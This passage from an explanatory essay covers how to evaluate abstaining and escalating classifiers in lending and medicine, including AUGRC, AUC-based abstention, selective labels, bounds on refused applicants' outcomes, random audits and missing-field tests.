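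Traub and colleagues divide the errors by all the cases instead of only the answered ones. The area under this new curve, called AUGRC, is the average share of all cases that the model answers and gets wrong. An error in first place now counts 10 times as much as one in last place, and Model A scores better. When they used AUGRC to compare 13 ways of scoring confidence on six image datasets, the top three changed on five of the datasets. On one dataset, many of the confident errors that had increased the old area involved ambiguous or mislabelled images, so the old measure may partly penalise models for labelling mistakes.

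Areas from different studies may not be comparable. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) explains that another common way of scaling the area gives slightly smaller figures than its own, and that pooling its five test sets can give a different result from averaging them. Some medical papers now report both areas, including *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026).

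An organisation that runs one system at one threshold needs the error rate at that threshold more than an average over all thresholds. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) points out that a policy can have a good area because it does well when it answers 50 to 70 percent of cases, yet do worse than another policy at 80 percent. Both areas also assign no penalty to escalated cases and leave out the reviewer's mistakes, so neither could distinguish the two kinds of reviewer in the lender's example.

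### Credit scores need a different abstention rule

Lenders often judge a credit model by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random borrower who repays as safer than a random one who defaults. *AUC-based Selective Classification* (Pugnana and Ruggieri, 2022) showed that the usual rule of abstaining when confidence is low can lower AUC.

Suppose a model gives 700 borrowers a 2 percent risk of default, 200 an 8 percent risk and 100 a 40 percent risk, and all three figures are right. Its AUC is 0.82. The model is least confident about the 100 borrowers at 40 percent, because their risk is closest to 50 percent. If it abstains on them, it drops 40 of the 70 defaulters, whom it had correctly placed in the riskiest group, and the AUC for the remaining borrowers falls to 0.66. If it abstains on 100 of the borrowers at 8 percent instead, the AUC rises to 0.83.

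Pugnana and Ruggieri's rule abstains on a band of intermediate scores, whose position depends on the model's AUC and the share of defaulters. They tested it on GiveMe, a public credit dataset in which 6.7 percent of people defaulted. When they lowered the target acceptance rate from 99 to 75 percent, the confidence rule reduced AUC from 0.861 to 0.738, while theirs raised it from 0.868 to 0.904. Their rule did worse on accuracy, which is the tradeoff for improving the ranking.

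A higher AUC among answered cases doesn't necessarily mean more profit. The lender with a 10 percent break-even rate most needs to rank people correctly near that rate, and AUC gives that region no extra weight. Traub and colleagues also object to averaging AUC over many acceptance rates, because the average gives too much weight to a few confident errors.

### What the records leave out

A lender evaluating a policy it already uses has to work from its records, which may not show what the model would have decided about the cases it escalated. The records also don't show whether refused applicants would have repaid, which is known as the selective labels problem.

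A lender that runs its own model can easily avoid the first gap by storing the model's output for every case, including escalated ones, without showing it to the reviewer. An outside auditor, or a customer who rents the model from a vendor, may not be able to do this.

*Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, 2023) presents a method for evaluators who see only the answers a model gives. It treats abstentions as missing values and estimates how well the model would have done if it had not been allowed to abstain. Suppose an auditor has 500 easy test cases and 500 hard ones. The model answers all the easy cases and gets 475 right. It answers a random 100 of the hard cases and gets 70 right. Its accuracy on answered cases is 545 out of 600, or 91 percent. But each answered hard case represents five hard cases, so the estimate for all 1,000 cases is 475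 + (5 × 70) = 825 correct, or 82.5 percent.

Choe and colleagues' full method combines this weighting with a second model that predicts accuracy for different kinds of cases. In one simulation, two models were 86 and 81 percent accurate on the cases they answered, but 86 and 74 percent accurate on all cases, so comparing them only on answered cases would have missed more than half the difference.

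The method needs test cases that the model didn't train on, and every case must have some chance of getting an answer. Most systems fail the second condition because they abstain whenever confidence is below a fixed threshold. If a model never answers a certain kind of case, nobody can tell how badly it would handle that kind. Choe and colleagues suggest that auditors require vendors to answer a small random share of the cases they would otherwise decline. The auditor also needs to know whether the answers were right, so the method doesn't help with refused applicants. It also evaluates the model alone, not the model together with its reviewers.

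### Whether reviewers improve the escalated cases

Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, ask how much having people decide instead of the model improves accuracy. If the records include the model's answers on escalated cases, the evaluator can compare them directly with the reviewers' answers.

Overall accuracy can hide how reviewers compare with the model on escalated cases. If escalating 10 percent of cases raises overall accuracy by 2 points, the reviewers are 20 points more accurate than the model on those cases. In a dataset of possible hate speech, people were about 30 points more accurate than the model on the tenth of posts it escalated. In a dataset of galaxy images, people did worse than the model when it escalated more than about a third of the images.

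If the records don't include the model's answers on escalated cases, the evaluator can compare cases just above and just below the escalation threshold, which economists call a regression discontinuity design. Suppose the model is right on 72 percent of the cases it narrowly keeps, and reviewers are right on 80 percent of the cases it narrowly escalates. The two sets of cases are almost equally difficult, so the estimated benefit of review is 8 percentage points.

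This works only if nothing else that affects accuracy changes abruptly at the threshold. It would fail, for example, if loan officers edited applications to keep them just below the threshold and avoid the extra work. *Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Cattaneo and Titiunik, 2021) reviews ways to check such designs. A check can reveal a problem, such as a suspiciously large number of cases on one side of the threshold, but passing it doesn't prove that the assumption holds.

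The result also applies only near the threshold. A lender can use it to decide whether to escalate slightly more or fewer cases, but it is little help with the hardest ones. Estimating it also requires a lot of data, and many of Palomba and colleagues' estimates on real datasets were too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

Palomba and colleagues also compared the effect of review for men and women in a set of chest X-rays, using the simpler method. When the model answered 80 percent of cases, people were 26 points more accurate than the model on the men's escalated X-rays. The estimates for women were smaller and not statistically different from zero. They conclude that escalation helped the men but not the women. That conclusion is too strong, because the results don't rule out a benefit for women. Still, a single figure for all patients would have hidden the weaker results for women.

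Both comparisons require knowing the right answer for the escalated cases, which a second expert can often supply for an X-ray but not for a refused loan.

### Putting limits on what refused applicants would have done

One approach is to predict the missing outcomes from those of similar people who got loans. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, tested this approach on 7,414 personal loan applications to Commonwealth Bank of Australia. They simulated who received a loan and who defaulted, so they had an outcome for every applicant. When they evaluated models only on applicants who received loans, they underestimated the difference in predicted risk between applicants from disadvantaged areas and others, and overestimated some models' AUC.

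This assumes that approval depended only on recorded facts, which was true in the simulation by design but often isn't for escalated cases.

*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) drops that assumption and calculates a range instead of a single figure. The reviewers with new documents approved 740 people, of whom 36 (4.9 percent) defaulted, and refused 260. With no assumptions, the number of those refused who would have repaid could be anything from 0 to 260.

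The evaluator can narrow the range by assuming that refused applicants are at least as risky as approved ones but at most ten times as risky. Between 134 and 247 of the 260 would then have repaid. Lowering the limit to five times narrows the range to 197 to 247, which excludes the true figure of 176. A narrow range may therefore reflect a strong assumption more than good evidence.

Other data can supply the limits. Blattner and Nelson, for example, used defaults on other debts as a stand-in for mortgage defaults. This approach helps here only if those defaults are as informative about refused applicants as about approved ones.

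Random assignment of cases to reviewers is another useful source of evidence. Suppose a lenient reviewer gets 100 applicants, approves 90 and sees 7 default. If all 100 had received loans, between 7 and 17 would have defaulted, depending on how many of the 10 she refused would have repaid. A strict reviewer approves 50 of his 100 and sees 2 default, so the range based on his records alone is 2 to 52. Because the applicants were assigned at random, the range of 7 to 17 should apply to his as well, apart from sampling error. This assumes that the reviewer affects whether people get a loan, but not whether they repay it.

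A lender that has refused everyone without a credit record has no default rate to multiply and no lenient reviewer to learn from, so the range for people like the 24-year-old is usually 0 to 100 percent again.

Rambachan and colleagues also suggest working backwards from a conclusion. In another set of loan data from the same Australian bank, a credit score seemed more accurate for people with higher incomes. The researchers calculated how much refused applicants would have to differ from approved ones for that gap to disappear. Someone who knows the bank can then judge whether a difference of that size is plausible.

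### What random audits cost

A lender can replace some of these assumptions with data by approving a random sample of the people its reviewers refused. Of the 260 they refused, 176 would repay and 84 would default, so these loans would lose about 223 each. Approving 26 of them would cost about 5,800, a quarter of the policy's profit. The pilot loans described earlier lost only 20 each because those applicants were a random sample of everyone without a score. Refused applicants are more likely to default, and the loss per loan grows as reviewers get better at identifying who will default.

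If 8 of the 26 defaulted, the lender could estimate that between about 130 and 220 of the 260 would have repaid. That range is wide, but it doesn't depend on a guess about how risky refused applicants are. Making the loans a tenth of the usual size would cut the cost to about 580, but would be a weaker test.

The lender can also audit the decisions its model makes alone. Sending a random 5 percent of 10,000 such cases to reviewers, at a cost of 15 per case, would cost 7,500. The audit would show where reviewers and the model disagree, but the lender would need later repayment data to tell which was right.

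A third kind of audit skips the review for a random share of cases. If the lender automatically refuses 50 of the 1,000 applicants, it loses about 1,150 in profit, and around 35 people who would have repaid miss out on a loan that a reviewer would have approved. Skipping the review may also be illegal where people have a right to one by a human. Storing the model's answers allows the same comparison of accuracy at almost no cost, so skipping reviews makes sense only for questions that can't be answered from that record, such as whether the wait itself drives people away. Even then, the lender could give a random group a faster review instead of none.

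### Results by group and by cause of the gap

The policy with the better reviewers led to 23,000 loans, of which only 4.9 percent defaulted. Here is one way those totals could divide between people who have never borrowed and recent immigrants.

| | Never borrowed (800) | Recently arrived (200) |
|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 100% | 100% |
| Typical wait | 2 days | 15 days |
| Repayers approved | 634 | 70 |
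| Repayers refused | 50 | 26 |
| Repayers who gave up | 20 | 80 |
| Defaulters approved | 33 | 3 |
| Defaulters refused | 58 | 11 |
| Defaulters who gave up | 5 | 10 |

In this example, 10 percent of the repayers who had never borrowed don't get a loan, compared with 60 percent of those who recently arrived. Most of the second group gave up while they waited for documents from abroad. If the lender counts only final decisions, it may leave out everyone who withdrew, which would raise its measured accuracy from 79 to 87 percent. The lender can't see the problem in its loan book either, because the new arrivals who did get loans defaulted slightly less often than the others.

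An evaluation should therefore report each row of this table for every cause of missing data and every relevant group of people:

- the share of cases escalated, because people whose cases go to review bear the delay and the extra paperwork;
- the waiting time, including the longest waits, since an average can hide a few people who wait for months;
- final refusals, including cases that the system closed because nobody replied;
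- errors in both directions, with a range for the repayers among refused applicants;
- the number of people who gave up, counted from the first application and not from the point when the file was complete.

A real lender can count most of these, but not the applicants it refused or lost who would have repaid. It has to estimate their number from an audit or calculate a range, which will be wider for smaller groups.

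Lenders can usually record why data is missing more easily than a person's race, which US lenders often don't have. Comparing causes also shows the lender what to fix. If there is a 15-day wait for foreign documents, for example, the lender could accept them in another form. A high refusal rate for one nationality is harder to act on because it could have many explanations.

### Deleting fields before release

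A lender can test how its system treats missing data before anyone applies. The lender takes complete files from past applicants, deletes one field from each, runs the files again and compares the results. The table shows this test on the 900 complete loans from the earlier income example, where only the 300 people with the lowest income are above the 10 percent break-even rate.

| | Average estimated risk | Approved |
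|---|---|---|
| Income on file | 7% | 600 |
| Income deleted, multiple imputation | 7% | 900 |
| Income deleted, mean inserted | 5% | 900 |
| Income deleted, default branch | 16.5% | 0 |
| Income deleted, missing indicator | 21% | 0 |

Deleting a field doesn't change how likely anyone was to repay, so the average estimated risk should stay at 7 percent. With the missing indicator, that average triples and 600 approvals become refusals, as in the payroll outage described earlier.

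The lender should check the estimates as well as the decisions. If the 900 people had defaulted at 12 percent on average, a lender using a perfectly calibrated model would refuse them all when their incomes were missing, so a move toward refusal isn't always a sign of bias. Inserting the mean, by contrast, gets everyone approved but underestimates their risk. A system with an escalation rule should take a further step on many of these files, such as asking for a payslip, because a third of the people have incomes that would put them above the break-even rate.

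Deleting fields shows how a system handles gaps that carry no information, but not whether it treats real gaps correctly. In the earlier example, the people who had left their income blank did default at 21 percent, so the missing indicator was right about them as a group. To find out whether a real gap carries information, the lender needs outcomes for people whose data had that gap. Deleting a borrower's credit history also doesn't make him equivalent to someone who has never borrowed.

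Other tests cover more of the process:

- Change only the recorded reason for a gap, for example from "applicant declined to say" to "connection failed", and check whether the system responds differently.
- Delete the same field from a whole day's files and see whether anyone notices.
- Give reviewers old files with known outcomes, with and without the extra documents, and measure how many repayers and defaulters they approve.
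- If a language model decides which cases to escalate, measure how often it does so on complete and incomplete versions of the same file, and repeat this whenever the model changes.

The reviewer test gives the lender the two approval rates in the profit formula before it pays for a thousand reviews. The result may be too favourable, because old files with known outcomes come only from people the lender approved, and reviewers may take more care when they know it is a test. No test on old files can measure how many applicants will withdraw, so the lender should start with a small share of applicants and count the withdrawals.
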